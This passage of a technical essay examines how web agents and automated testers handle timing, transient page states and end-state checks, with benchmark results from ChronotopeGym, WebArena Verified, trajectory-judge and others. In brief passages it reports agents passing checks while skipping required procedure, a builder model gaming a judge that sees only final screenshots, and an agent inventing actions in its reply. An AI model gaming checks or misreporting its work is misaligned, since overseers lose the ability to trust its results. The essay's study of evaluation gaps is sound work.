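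*Scheduled and outside events* follow a timetable or depend on other people. To test the ten-minute hold, a second user should try to take the slot after nine minutes, when the site must refuse, and again just after ten, when it must accept. To test how the site handles another user's booking, the tester opens the calendar in one session, books Room B in another and watches the first calendar. The customer may not have said whether that calendar should update immediately or whether the site need only refuse a conflicting booking at confirmation.

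FronTalk's test cases for the personal blog require the featured posts to rotate every ten seconds and the subscription form to have a small animation when the page loads. The animation may end before the agent's first screenshot, and the agent has no command for reloading the page. It also has no command for waiting, so it can see the posts rotate only if enough time passes while it does something else. Even then, an agent that gets a screenshot every five seconds can hardly tell a ten-second rotation from a twelve-second one unless it knows when the browser took each screenshot.

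### A notice that lasts three seconds

Suppose the confirmation notice is visible from 0.4 to 3.4 seconds after the click on "Confirm". A screenshot at 0.2 seconds still shows the form, and one at 8 seconds shows the calendar without a notice, so both suggest that the notice does not exist.

A site that never shows a notice would produce the same two screenshots, so the tester can't tell the difference. The two calendars posed a similar problem because the tester lacked the right action, whereas here it doesn't see the page at the right moment.

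Missing a transient state can also cause a false pass. If the site shows "Could not save your booking" for three seconds and the tester misses it, the rest of the page may look normal.

A fixed wait of two seconds would catch the notice in this example. But on another site with a slower server, the notice might be visible from 4 to 7 seconds after the click. The first site's notice would be gone by then, so no single wait works for both sites, and someone testing a newly generated site doesn't know its timing in advance.

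Taking screenshots regularly helps if they are frequent enough. If an agent takes one every d seconds and the notice lasts L seconds, the chance of catching it is

min(1, L/d)

provided that the notice is equally likely to start at any point between two screenshots. A three-second notice has a 60% chance of appearing in screenshots taken every five seconds, and a 38% chance if they are eight seconds apart.

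However, when the agent's own click triggers a notice, the notice's timing depends on the click. An agent that always looks 0.2 seconds and 8 seconds after clicking will miss a notice that appears and disappears between those two looks, no matter how often it repeats the test.

### One step, four events

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separate four events that a single response time hides:

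- E, the *environment change*: something relevant to the task changes on the page.
- O, the *observation*: a picture of the page becomes available to the software that controls the agent.
- D, the *decision*: the agent's action becomes final.
- A, the *action receipt*: the application receives the action.

The total delay is not enough to explain a failure. In two runs, an agent had to click a notification before it disappeared, and both clicks failed after 400 milliseconds passed between the agent's observation of the page and the page's receipt of the click. In one run, the notification disappeared after the decision was final, so delivering the click faster might have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the decision, but the agent's latest picture still showed it, so the agent needed a newer picture.

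Depending on the order of events, a response can fail in four ways:

| Failure | How it happens | Example on the booking site |
|---|---|---|
| *Missed* | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | The notice comes and goes between two screenshots |
| *Stale* | Newer evidence is available, but the agent acts on older evidence | A new screenshot shows 10:00 as taken, but the agent still tries to book it |
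| *Invalidated* | The action is right when it becomes final but wrong when it arrives | A banner pushes "Confirm" down just before the click lands |
| *Late* | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The agent confirms after the hold has expired |

To study these failures, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a set of five small tasks. The agent has to click a disappearing notification, click a moving balloon, type a code that may be replaced, click a button that a banner may push down, or follow a trading signal that may reverse. Each task can run under three conditions:

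- In *Paused*, the task stands still while the agent thinks.
- In *Replay*, the agent receives the same changing pictures as in a live run, at the same times, but an action that was right for the first picture still counts.
- In *Live*, the pictures and the task both move on, and an action counts only if it is right when it arrives.

Comparing Paused with Replay shows whether the changing pictures themselves confuse the agent. Comparing Replay with Live shows how much performance the agent loses because the page keeps changing while it decides.

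The success rate of one agent, which planned its actions and located their targets in separate steps, fell from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live. Chen and Wang give these figures in their introduction without naming the task, so it is hard to say how general the drop is. Their single-task results are easier to interpret. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to respond to a notification that disappeared after 4 seconds. It succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial.

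Success also fell from 100% to 0% when the balloon moved at 8 pixels per second, even though the agent clicked before the deadline. If the agent takes five seconds to respond, the balloon has moved 40 pixels from where the agent saw it.

### Updating a click before it is sent

Chen and Wang then tested whether newer evidence alone would help. They kept the model call, the time of the decision and the time of receipt the same, and changed only which picture supplied the click coordinates. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicking on the balloon's latest observed position instead of its original one raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Since the response time was the same, outdated coordinates must have caused the misses.

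A simpler remedy would be to ask the model again whenever the page changes. The table shows how many of 100 trials succeeded with Qwen3.8-27B:

| Task | Keep the original action | Ask the model again | Update the pending action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
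| Site replaces the code once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes the button down | 0 | not reported | 100 |

Asking again delayed the agent by as much as 6.1 seconds, during which a moving balloon kept moving. This approach worked well only when the page changed once and then stayed still. An update took about a millisecond.

These updates were fast partly because they were specific to each task, which Chen and Wang acknowledge as a limitation. The software was set up in advance to find a balloon or read a code. With a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating the click raised success on the balloon task from 0% to only 69%. New coordinates also can't help when the trading signal reverses, because the agent then needs a different action. The experiment convincingly identifies the cause of the misses, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose agent could reach 100% on an unfamiliar page.

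### From doing tasks to testing pages

ChronotopeGym studies agents that do tasks on pages that work as intended, so a failure can't mean that the page is broken. An evaluating agent doesn't know whether the page works, and may blame the page for its own slowness. With success rates of 96% in Replay and 29% in Live, a tester that reported every failed attempt as a defect would wrongly fail 4% of working pages in Replay and 71% in Live. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate, because a real tester could try again or look for other evidence.

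Missed and stale evidence should matter at least as much to a tester. An agent that books a room for a user can miss the confirmation notice and still complete its task. But if the test case is about the notice, an agent that misses it has not performed the test.

Invalidated and late actions are harder to interpret because they can reveal real faults in the page. If a banner pushes "Confirm" down two seconds after the page appears, people will also click in the wrong place. An agent that updates its click will hit the button and may pass the page. That is right for an agent booking a room, but in a test it hides a fault, as does the web verb that retries a drag until it works.

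A tester should therefore click the button at its new position to check what the button does, and record when and how far it moved. Whether the movement counts as a defect depends on how quickly people react. A notification that disappeared after four seconds was too fast for the Qwen agent, but many people would have had time to click it.

Researchers could also use the three conditions to check the testers. They would run a tester on pages known to work, once in Paused and once in Live, and any additional false fails in Live would be due to the page changing while the tester decides. Repeating this with broken pages would show whether timing also causes false passes. ChronotopeGym doesn't include such an experiment, since all its agents had tasks to complete.

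### Recording between screenshots

A tester can avoid missing a transient state by recording the page continuously. FronTalk's *ViewAnimation* tool records the page between two screenshots. Li and Shi built a more general system that captures the screen about three times a second, gives the model up to five of these images at each step, and transcribes any speech. The model writes a short description of what is new, and this description stays in its record after the software removes the images.

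In one test, a panel rotated through five customer reviews, and the agent had to count how many contained the word "excellent". A screenshot could show only one review at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the right answer in three steps by keeping notes on each review it saw.

Li and Shi tested the system on *DynaCU-Bench*, a set of 100 browser tasks with changing pictures or sound. The tasks involve disappearing notices, live dashboards, phone calls, games and documents that somebody else is editing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38% with ordinary screenshots and 82% with the full system. Repeating the full-system run twice gave 78% and 76%, so the true figure is probably a little below 82%. GPT-5.4 rose from 37% to 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 21% to 69%.

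Of Claude's 44-point gain, 19 points came from a structured record with a list of the page's elements and the model's own earlier steps, 18 from written descriptions, 6 from speech transcripts and 1 directly from the extra pictures. Once the model was describing the pictures, they added about 10 points. But removing the pictures raised the score of a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, from 45% to 57%.

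A written description is also only the model's account of what it saw. If the model misreads the notice "booking not saved" as "booking saved", the error stays in the record after the picture is gone. Testers should therefore store the pictures, even if the model no longer needs them, so that a person can check the verdict.

The system's filter would also need adjusting for testing. It saves computation by skipping any picture in which fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. On a 1,440 by 900 screen, 1% is 12,960 pixels. A 200 by 50 notice covers only 10,000, so the filter could discard every picture of it.

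### Knowing when to look

The main difficulty in *DynamicGUIBench* is that relevant changes happen between screenshots. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 149 tasks in ten desktop application categories, including Chrome. In one task, a message briefly appears with a cache error and an instruction to click "Refresh". Agents that missed the message kept clicking "Login". The best existing agent completed 15.1% of all tasks, while the researchers' own agent, which reviews a recording of the screen, completed 22.1%.

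Most of the models were small or from 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current agents would perform. Most of the gain came from parts of the system other than the recording, including a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, that commented on the agent's progress. When a small model did this job instead, the whole system scored only 11.3%. Adding a method that selects informative frames raised the score from 15.1% to 17.4%, or by about three tasks.

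Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing informative frames matters more than having many of them. Li and Shi found the opposite, with five methods of choosing frames all scoring between 56% and 58% on their benchmark. On DynamicGUIBench, adding one evenly sampled frame gave a score of 16.8%, about one task fewer than the selection method alone. Neither set of results gives much reason to build an elaborate frame selector.

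How long the agent watches may matter more. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with *LivingScreen*, a benchmark of 499 tasks on a copy of a short-video app in which the videos keep playing. An agent can take a screenshot, record a clip of any length or let time pass. People succeeded in 94.0% of tasks and watched 9.7% of the available video. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 69.3% and watched 11.9%.

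The differences were larger on the hardest tasks, such as checking a disputed claim against several videos:

| Who did the task | Share of video watched | Success |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.1% | 57.4% |
| Seed-1.8 | 53.1% | 45.5% |
| Seed-1.6 | 6.5% | 10.9% |

Yao and colleagues identify watching too much or too little as the models' main weakness. The table is consistent with this explanation for the two Seed models, but Gemini watched nearly as much as people did and still failed far more often. It may have watched the wrong parts or misunderstood what it saw. Models that accept only still images scored lower overall than most that accept video, so the benchmark partly measures which inputs a model can use.

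Testers have an advantage here because they often know when to watch closely. On the booking site, the notice should follow the click on "Confirm", so the tester can record at a high rate for ten seconds after that click and much less often at other times. The tester can't plan this way for a fault that appears at an unexpected moment, such as an error message that flashes up while the user is filling in the form.

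### Waiting for a condition

A tester can wait for an event rather than a fixed time. Wang and colleagues make WebCatalyst's browser wait until network traffic has stopped before the agent starts. This suits delayed loading because testing starts sooner on a fast site than on a slow one. But traffic may never stop on a page that repeatedly requests new bookings from the server, and another page may finish its downloads before it has drawn the calendar.

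For the notice, the condition could be "an element with the word 'confirmed' appears". The tester has to start watching before it clicks. If it clicks first and then spends five seconds writing the command to watch, the notice will be gone. The tester also needs to know what wording to look for. If the site displays "Your room is reserved", a condition that requires "confirmed" will never be met.

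Every such test needs a time limit, since a broken site might never show the notice. A limit of ten seconds would catch a notice that appears after 0.4 seconds or after 4. The choice of limit matters most when the tester doesn't see the notice, because the tester can report only that it did not appear within ten seconds. However, a generous limit doesn't slow down tests of working sites, because the wait ends as soon as the notice appears.

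Waiting for a condition works less well for testing motion. A tester could wait for the calendar to stop sliding and then click safely, but it would need the recorded frames to judge whether the slide was smooth.

### Stopping the page's clock

WebCatalyst goes further and stops time on the page. Once the page has loaded, it pauses Playwright's *virtual clock*, which supplies the time to the page's scripts, and the page's time then advances only when WebCatalyst moves it forward. A game character therefore stays in place while the agent chooses an action, so the page still matches the picture the agent received, even if the agent is slow.

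After an ordinary click, the software advances the clock by 50 milliseconds and takes a screenshot. If the booking page's script times the notice to appear after 0.4 seconds, the screenshot is too early to show it. The agent can then use its "wait" command to move the clock forward by one second. The notice appears and stays on the screen for as long as the model needs. Waiting uses one of the agent's eight turns, and the agent has to suspect that something will appear.

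When the agent holds down a key or button, the software can also take screenshots after 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds, and so on until the hold ends, which helps capture movement and other changes. To save time and money during training, Wang and colleagues gave the judge only the screenshots from before and after each action. A builder model could therefore produce a jerky animation without losing reward, as long as the final screenshot looked right.

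Pausing the clock lets a slow tester see everything, but it also prevents the test from showing whether a person could react in time. If the notice lasted only a fifth of a second, the agent could stop the clock, read it and mark the page as passing. A game in which an enemy crosses the screen in a tenth of a second would also seem playable. In ChronotopeGym, one agent's success on the notification task stayed at 96% in Paused however soon the notification disappeared, but its success in Live fell.

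WebCatalyst already lets the agent delay the start of an action by a chosen amount of page time, which could help. If the software always added a delay typical of human reactions, the enemy would keep moving for that long before each key press, and the tester could check whether the game was still playable. Reading a notice takes longer than reacting to a moving object, so the delay would have to depend on the test case.

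The clock also controls only the page, not a remote server. Suppose the tester moves the page's clock forward by ten minutes to test the hold. The countdown on the page reaches zero, but only a few seconds have passed on the server, which still holds the slot. A second user then tries to book it, the server rejects the booking, and the tester wrongly reports that holds never expire.

The page's clock can also fall behind the server's. If the model spends eleven real minutes thinking while the page's clock advances by two, the page still shows eight minutes left, but the server has already released the slot. The server rejects the booking, and the tester reports another fault that isn't there. WebCatalyst avoids these problems because it tests single-file pages. For the booking site, a tester would have to control the server's clock as well, ask the builder to make the hold's length adjustable,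 or wait ten minutes.

### Games and shared calendars

Kong and colleagues left games and complex real-time systems with several users out of WebTestBench. They argued that these applications change too quickly for agents that read the DOM or screenshots, and that agents at the time could not test them.

Agents that test games appeared soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe one used in *Cookie-Bench*, a benchmark of generated web pages that includes small browser games. A planning model reads the game's code and writes a test plan, UI-TARS plays the game, and the evaluator reviews the record of its actions and then adjusts the scores for appearance and functionality. WebCatalyst's tester also plays games, and its scores correlated well with those of human players, as described earlier.

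For games, Kong and colleagues' exclusion now looks too cautious, although WebCatalyst avoids the problem of speed by making the game wait for the agent. Speed still matters when the game runs in real time. Games were the only group of DynaCU-Bench tasks on which Li and Shi's system generally lowered scores, because the extra processing delayed the agent's actions.

Real-time systems with several users remain hard to test. Pausing one browser doesn't stop the other users or the server, and a recording of one screen can't show what another user did. DynaCU-Bench includes shared documents, but its agents have to respond to other people's edits, not judge whether the software handles them correctly. On the booking site, a tester could pause the clock to examine the notice and the sliding calendar, but should leave every clock running to test the hold and the overlap rule.

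## What a pass at the end of a task establishes

Suppose an agent has to book Room B for Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00, and its run ends on a page that displays "Your room is reserved". An *end-state check* is a scripted test of the final page, the agent's answer or a database record, which ignores how the agent got there. A check that searches the last page for the word "reserved" passes this run. Anyone who concludes that the agent did the task properly, and can be trusted with similar ones, is making four assumptions:

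- The check reads all the state that matters.
- It accepts every valid result.
- It rejects lucky and harmful routes.
- The run was typical.

All four can fail on the booking site. The server may display the confirmation page without saving the booking, and a check of the page alone would still pass.

If a user asks for "Room B or another room with a projector" and the agent books Room D, which has a projector, a check that looks only for Room B rejects a valid result. Such false failures don't make a pass less reliable, but they lower the measured success rate.

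An agent asked to book Room B for ten o'clock could succeed by luck if the form happened to open with that room and time already selected and the agent pressed "Confirm" without reading it. It could also cause harm by cancelling a colleague's booking to free the slot. In both cases, the new record would look exactly like one from a proper booking.

The run may also have taken place on a quiet evening with a fast connection and no other users, whereas most people book meeting rooms at busier times.

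### When the last step depends on the others

End-to-end validation is useful because one pass is evidence about every step it depended on. Suppose a tester books a slot, cancels the booking and books the same slot again. If the second booking appears in the calendar, the login, the form and the cancel function must all have worked well enough to allow it. The connections between them must also have worked, and separate tests of each part could miss a fault there. The tester learns much less from a failure, because any step may have caused it and it may hide later faults.

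A task can pass even when the site has mistakes that cancel each other out. Suppose a time-zone error makes the form save every booking an hour late, and a matching error makes the calendar display every booking an hour earlier than its saved time. A booking for 10:00 appears at 10:00, the site refuses overlapping bookings, and cancelling frees the right slot. But the database stores 11:00, and the screen outside the meeting room shows 11:00 too because it reads the database directly. No test that uses only the website can find this fault, however many steps it has.

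A check that reads only the database passes a site that saves bookings correctly but never shows them to anyone. A careful test compares both the page and the database record with the time the user asked for.

The argument also covers only the steps that the ending depends on. The site may be supposed to email everyone invited to the meeting, but no later step needs that email, so the workflow can finish even if the site never sends it. Effects like this need separate checks.

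### How WebArena's checks were repaired

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes the three kinds of check that WebArena originally used. The first searches the agent's answer for expected text, the second compares the browser's final URL with the correct one, and the third inspects the resulting state of the website.

Text searches can easily accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. A search for "5" accepts the answer "15", and a search for "January" rejects "Jan". Checking the page address can also produce a false pass. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to a repaired release of the WebArena benchmark, gives the example of an agent that has to retrieve some data but only opens the page that contains it. The original check passed such runs because the agent had reached the right page.

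El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *WebArena Verified*, audited all 812 WebArena tasks. They clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected checks that did not match their tasks, and verified the stored data when a task should change something. The agent must now answer in a fixed structure, stating whether it retrieved data, changed data or navigated to a page, whether it succeeded, and what it found. If it failed, it gives a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied".

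The checking software then converts the answer to a standard form. In one task, the agent has to count a shop's successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. A sample answer labels the months "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May", and the software expands the abbreviations before it compares the numbers.

The changes reduced false negatives, meaning successful runs marked as failures, by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested in the audit. If that figure is a relative reduction, most of the false negatives remain, but if it is in percentage points, the improvement is large. A large improvement was possible because the scripted checks in AgentRewardBench had rejected many successful runs.

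The released software judges many tasks from a recording of the traffic between browser and server. ServiceNow lists the evidence as the address, the type of request and the server's status code. A redesigned page therefore doesn't break the check, and researchers can rescore an old run without starting the websites.

On the booking site, such a check would look for a request to book Room B at ten and a response that reports success. Finding both is good evidence of a booking on WebArena's sites, which run established software. A newly generated site may report success without saving the booking, which is the kind of fault a tester is looking for. On such a site, the check has to read the stored record, or at least open the calendar again in a new session.

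Checking the traffic can also fail an agent that completed the task by a valid route. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* presents an agent that calls a site's programming interface directly, so it doesn't produce all the browser traffic that the new checks expect. For tasks that WebArena had scored by the answer or the resulting state, the agent's developers kept the revised instructions but went back to the older checks.

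Researchers can test a check before relying on it. According to *AgentProofBench* (2026), the VerifierBench benchmark tests automatically written checks on valid alternatives, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. For the booking task, a developer could confirm that the check passes a valid booking of Room D but fails a booking for the wrong Tuesday and a page that displays "reserved" when no booking record exists.

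The benchmark's harder subset has two published sizes. The paper's abstract gives 137 tasks, which would shrink an evaluation by 83%. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* and download page, *WebArena-Verified* (2026), both give 258, which shrinks it by only about 68%. The download page lists announcements up to February 2026, so 258 is the current number. The selection used runs by eight agents to estimate each task's difficulty and limited how many tasks could come from one category. The subset includes all 48 tasks that span several sites. A score on "WebArena Verified Hard" is hard to interpret without the number of tasks.

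### The right refund by the wrong route

Suppose company policy requires a manager's approval before anyone books the boardroom, but the site doesn't enforce it. An agent that skips the approval leaves the same booking record as one that gets it. A check of the final state can't distinguish the two unless the approval leaves a record too.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much a judge misses in such cases. In a simulated customer-support desk, an agent looks up orders, reads the refund policy, checks whether the customer is eligible and pays refunds. A script handled every case correctly, and Mohammadi copied these runs, adding exactly one known mistake to each copy. This gave 300 faulty runs, 50 for each kind of mistake. The judges also saw 100 correct runs.

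Two of the judges used the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The *reply judge* saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The *step judge* saw the whole run and had instructions to check every step. Mohammadi compares them by *paired discrimination*:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags everything has a Δ of 0, and a perfect judge has a Δ of 1. The second column below follows from the study's design and shows what an error-free check of the final refund or referral would catch.

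| Mistake in the run | Caught by a perfect end-state check | Reply judge, Δ | Step judge, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pays the refund without checking eligibility | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stops before acting | 100% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
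| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The perfect end-state check would miss 175 of the 300 faults. The reply judge is worse than the end-state check at detecting wrong refunds, because the copied reply still states the authorised amount.

The zeros were predictable, since these four mistakes leave the reply unchanged, so the judge receives the same text as for the correct run. Its ordinary detection rate on them was still between 34% and 76%, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. Anyone who tests a judge only on faulty runs could mistake such a rate for an ability to find faults. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with newer software, the detection rate fell to between 20% and 26%, although the judge's input had not changed.

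The step judge could see the agent's steps, but this didn't make it check the reply. Mohammadi tested it with four invented promises. The judge caught one all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one reply, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records. The judge found all six steps correct and accepted the run.

The judge's instructions also mattered. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply reached a Δ of 0.69 on the four mistakes that leave the reply unchanged.

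These results show which faults a judge can detect, not how common the faults are. In 60 further conversations, a language model played the agent in place of the script. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs. All 13 had stopped too early, and 10 had the wrong outcome, which an end-state check would have caught. The checker can't detect two of the six kinds of mistake, so the real share of faults that leave the final state intact may be higher. Mohammadi also cites work on τ-bench, a benchmark that compares the final database with the expected one. Agents in that work passed despite breaking the required procedure.

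How much the steps an agent takes matter depends on the task. Any harmless way of opening a to-do list is fine, but for refunds, or for booking a boardroom that needs approval, the procedure is part of what the user asked for.

### "It worked once" and "it works"

A single pass shows that a feature can work. "The booking site works" is a claim about other users, rooms, days and connections too.

If a feature works with probability p on each attempt, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability pⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, n passes without a failure rule out values of p below

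0.05^(1/n)

One pass therefore rules out only success rates below 5%. Ten passes rule out rates below 74%, 20 rule out rates below 86%, and 59 rule out rates below 95%.

Even 59 passes apply only to the conditions tested. If the site fails for bookings that run past midnight, a tester can book Room B at ten o'clock a thousand times without discovering the fault. Repetition reveals intermittent faults, such as a server that sometimes responds too late, but finding a fault tied to a particular input requires testing different inputs.

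The tester's own errors also limit what a pass is worth. As before, let s be the chance that the tester passes a working feature and c the chance that it fails a broken one. Let w be the share of features that work. The probability that a feature works, given that it passed, is

sw / (sw + (1 − c)(1 − w))

A pass from the same tester is weaker evidence that a feature works when the builder model is weaker. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.7, 82% of passes are correct if the builder gets 60% of its features right, but only 43% are correct if it gets 20% right.

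### Tasks that expire

A website can also change between tests. While preparing their own 2025 benchmark, Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection based on real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. If the tasks expired steadily over about two years, roughly a quarter of them expired each year.

Xue and colleagues' benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They took 167 tasks from the old collection, rewrote 24, adapted 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. A person needs at most five steps for 83 of the tasks and at least eleven for 74. They excluded sites with strong protection against bots, and they plan to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. Replacing tasks keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may then cover different tasks.

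One test used a very simple agent that wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without using the site any further. The agent solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, it solved 22%, including about half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones. A pass on WebVoyager, the older benchmark, was therefore often weak evidence that an agent could operate a website.

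*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) examined all 643 WebVoyager tasks and identified 11 shortcomings in the tasks and in how people run them. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had passed or soon would. Researchers who updated the dates did so in different ways, which changes the difficulty, because reaching a date eight months away may take eight clicks in a calendar. About 15% of the tasks hardly needed a web agent. One was to find the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model can probably give without browsing.

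Developers had also changed the test to different degrees. The company Skyvern replaced a request for a five-star cookie recipe with one for at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Browser Use, a developer of web agents, dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. It also had people review only the runs that its automatic judge had rejected or could not decide on, which corrected false fails but left every false pass in the score.

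The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each names the website the agent must use, and a script sets dates a fixed number of days from the test, such as 20 days ahead. People may solve CAPTCHAs for the agent, and a run may restart only after an outside problem such as a site outage. Two annotators agreed on 95.9% of verdicts.

Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. The new tasks are partly harder, and OpenAI had removed an unknown number of the old ones, so the 18-point difference doesn't measure how much OpenAI's figure was inflated. The difference does show that a WebVoyager score means little without the exact task list and rules.

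### The same shop in six designs

On live sites, the design, the contents and a task's correct answer may all change at once. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) changes only the design. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on different periods of web design, with the same articles, products and tasks in every version. The 231 tasks in six versions make 1,386 test items, and people succeeded in 97.1% of them.

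The table shows success rates in percent for two small open models. Version 1 is the oldest design, version 5 is a busy modern one and version 6 is a plain interface.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, reads the page's HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, sees numbered screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, untrained | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
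| Qwen-3 4B, trained on version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The same model's success rate varied across designs by almost 19 points with screenshots and by about seven with HTML. Training on a single old version helped very little on that version and roughly halved the success rate on the modern one. Training on five versions carried over well to the sixth, which the model had not seen.

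The models are small, and these sites change more than most do in one redesign, so larger models would probably vary less on ordinary redesigns. The pattern still matters for website testing. All six versions work, but a test that counted the agent's failures as faults in the page would score some versions lower because of their design alone.

### A connection that drops after "Confirm"

Replicas usually run on a fast and reliable network. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a program between the agent and the website. The program can delay or replace what the server sends, so it can simulate lost connections, server errors and scripts that load ten seconds late without changes to the agent or the benchmark. A person would normally refresh the page in such cases.

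They used a different agent for each benchmark, always with GPT-4o, and then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after an error. These are the success rates:

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error → with instruction | Server error → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 660 tasks | 12.4% | 3.7% → 7.1% | 5.3% → 9.0% |
| REAL, 112 tasks on copies of popular sites | 17.0% | 4.5% → 3.6% | 7.1% → 8.9% |
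| WebVoyager, 643 tasks | 42.0% | 2.0% → 41.0% | 30.0% → 41.0% |

On WebVoyager, adding one paragraph to the prompt restored nearly all of the lost performance, so the agent had mostly been giving up on tasks it could still do. However, the paper's text gives a much smaller gain for server errors than its table does. On WebArena, network errors cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, and the added paragraph raised it only to 6.4, which suggests that the agent still often gave up early. Scripts that loaded late did little harm on WebVoyager's live sites but more on WebArena's replicas, which load fewer scripts, so each delay affected a larger part of the page.

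GPT-4o is an old model, and current agents may well recover more often. The method is still useful, and it could test websites as well as agents. Suppose the user presses "Confirm", the server saves the booking, and the connection drops before the response arrives. The user sees an error and presses "Confirm" again. A good site detects the repeated request, while a worse one books the room twice or refuses because the user's first booking has already taken the slot. A tester on a perfect connection would never see this, but Kara and colleagues' program could produce it on demand by replacing the server's response.

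### What realism costs

On a replica of a website, researchers can restore the same starting state, give two agents identical pages and change one thing at a time. The replica, however, contains only the difficulties somebody built into it. Live sites have real pop-ups, stock and bot detection, but if an agent's score on them falls by five points between March and June, the cause may be a change in the agent, a change in the sites, or the test being run from a different country.

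Making live tests repeatable also makes them somewhat less realistic. When a person solves the CAPTCHAs, as in Emergence WebVoyager, the results are better for comparing two agents but overstate how often an agent would finish a user's task without help. A laboratory comparing models has good reason to remove such obstacles, but a company that wants to know how many bookings will succeed should include the failures they cause.

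Replicas also decay, though more slowly. *Web$hell* (2026) could run only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because a large Wikipedia file was no longer available for download. The same researchers had to drop questions from a benchmark on live sites because pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer. Recorded traffic lets anyone reproduce the verdict on an old run, but it can't show what a new agent would do.

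A replica with deliberate variations in design and network quality seems the better choice for measuring the effect of a change to an agent. A smaller live test can then show whether the improvement carries over, provided it is reported with its date, its location and a list of the tasks left out.

### Scores in late 2026

The 2025 results for Operator, 61% on Online-Mind2Web and 68.6% on Emergence WebVoyager, are out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OSWorld 2.0 tasks span a whole computer, so these scores are only indirect evidence of how well the models use websites. The scores probably include partial credit, because even the best agents on that month's leaderboard fully completed fewer than half of the tasks. For the web tasks of Mind2Web,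 OpenAI reports a gain in speed, not success, with Astra and updated control software finishing 1.9 times faster than the GPT-5.6 Sol set-up.

Scores on the web benchmarks themselves come from less direct sources. The news site Aigazine reports that the older GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena Verified and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web. On the original WebArena, the top score on Steel.dev's leaderboard is 74.3% with 13 tasks excluded, or 73.2% when all 812 tasks are counted.

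GPT-5.4's score of 92.8% also shows why judges need new tests as agents improve. In the 2025 study, WebJudge wrongly failed about 23% of successful runs on Online-Mind2Web. At that rate, an agent that completed every task would have scored only about 77%. Whatever judged the GPT-5.4 runs must therefore have accepted successful runs much more readily, so the error rates measured in 2025 can't be used to correct the newer score.
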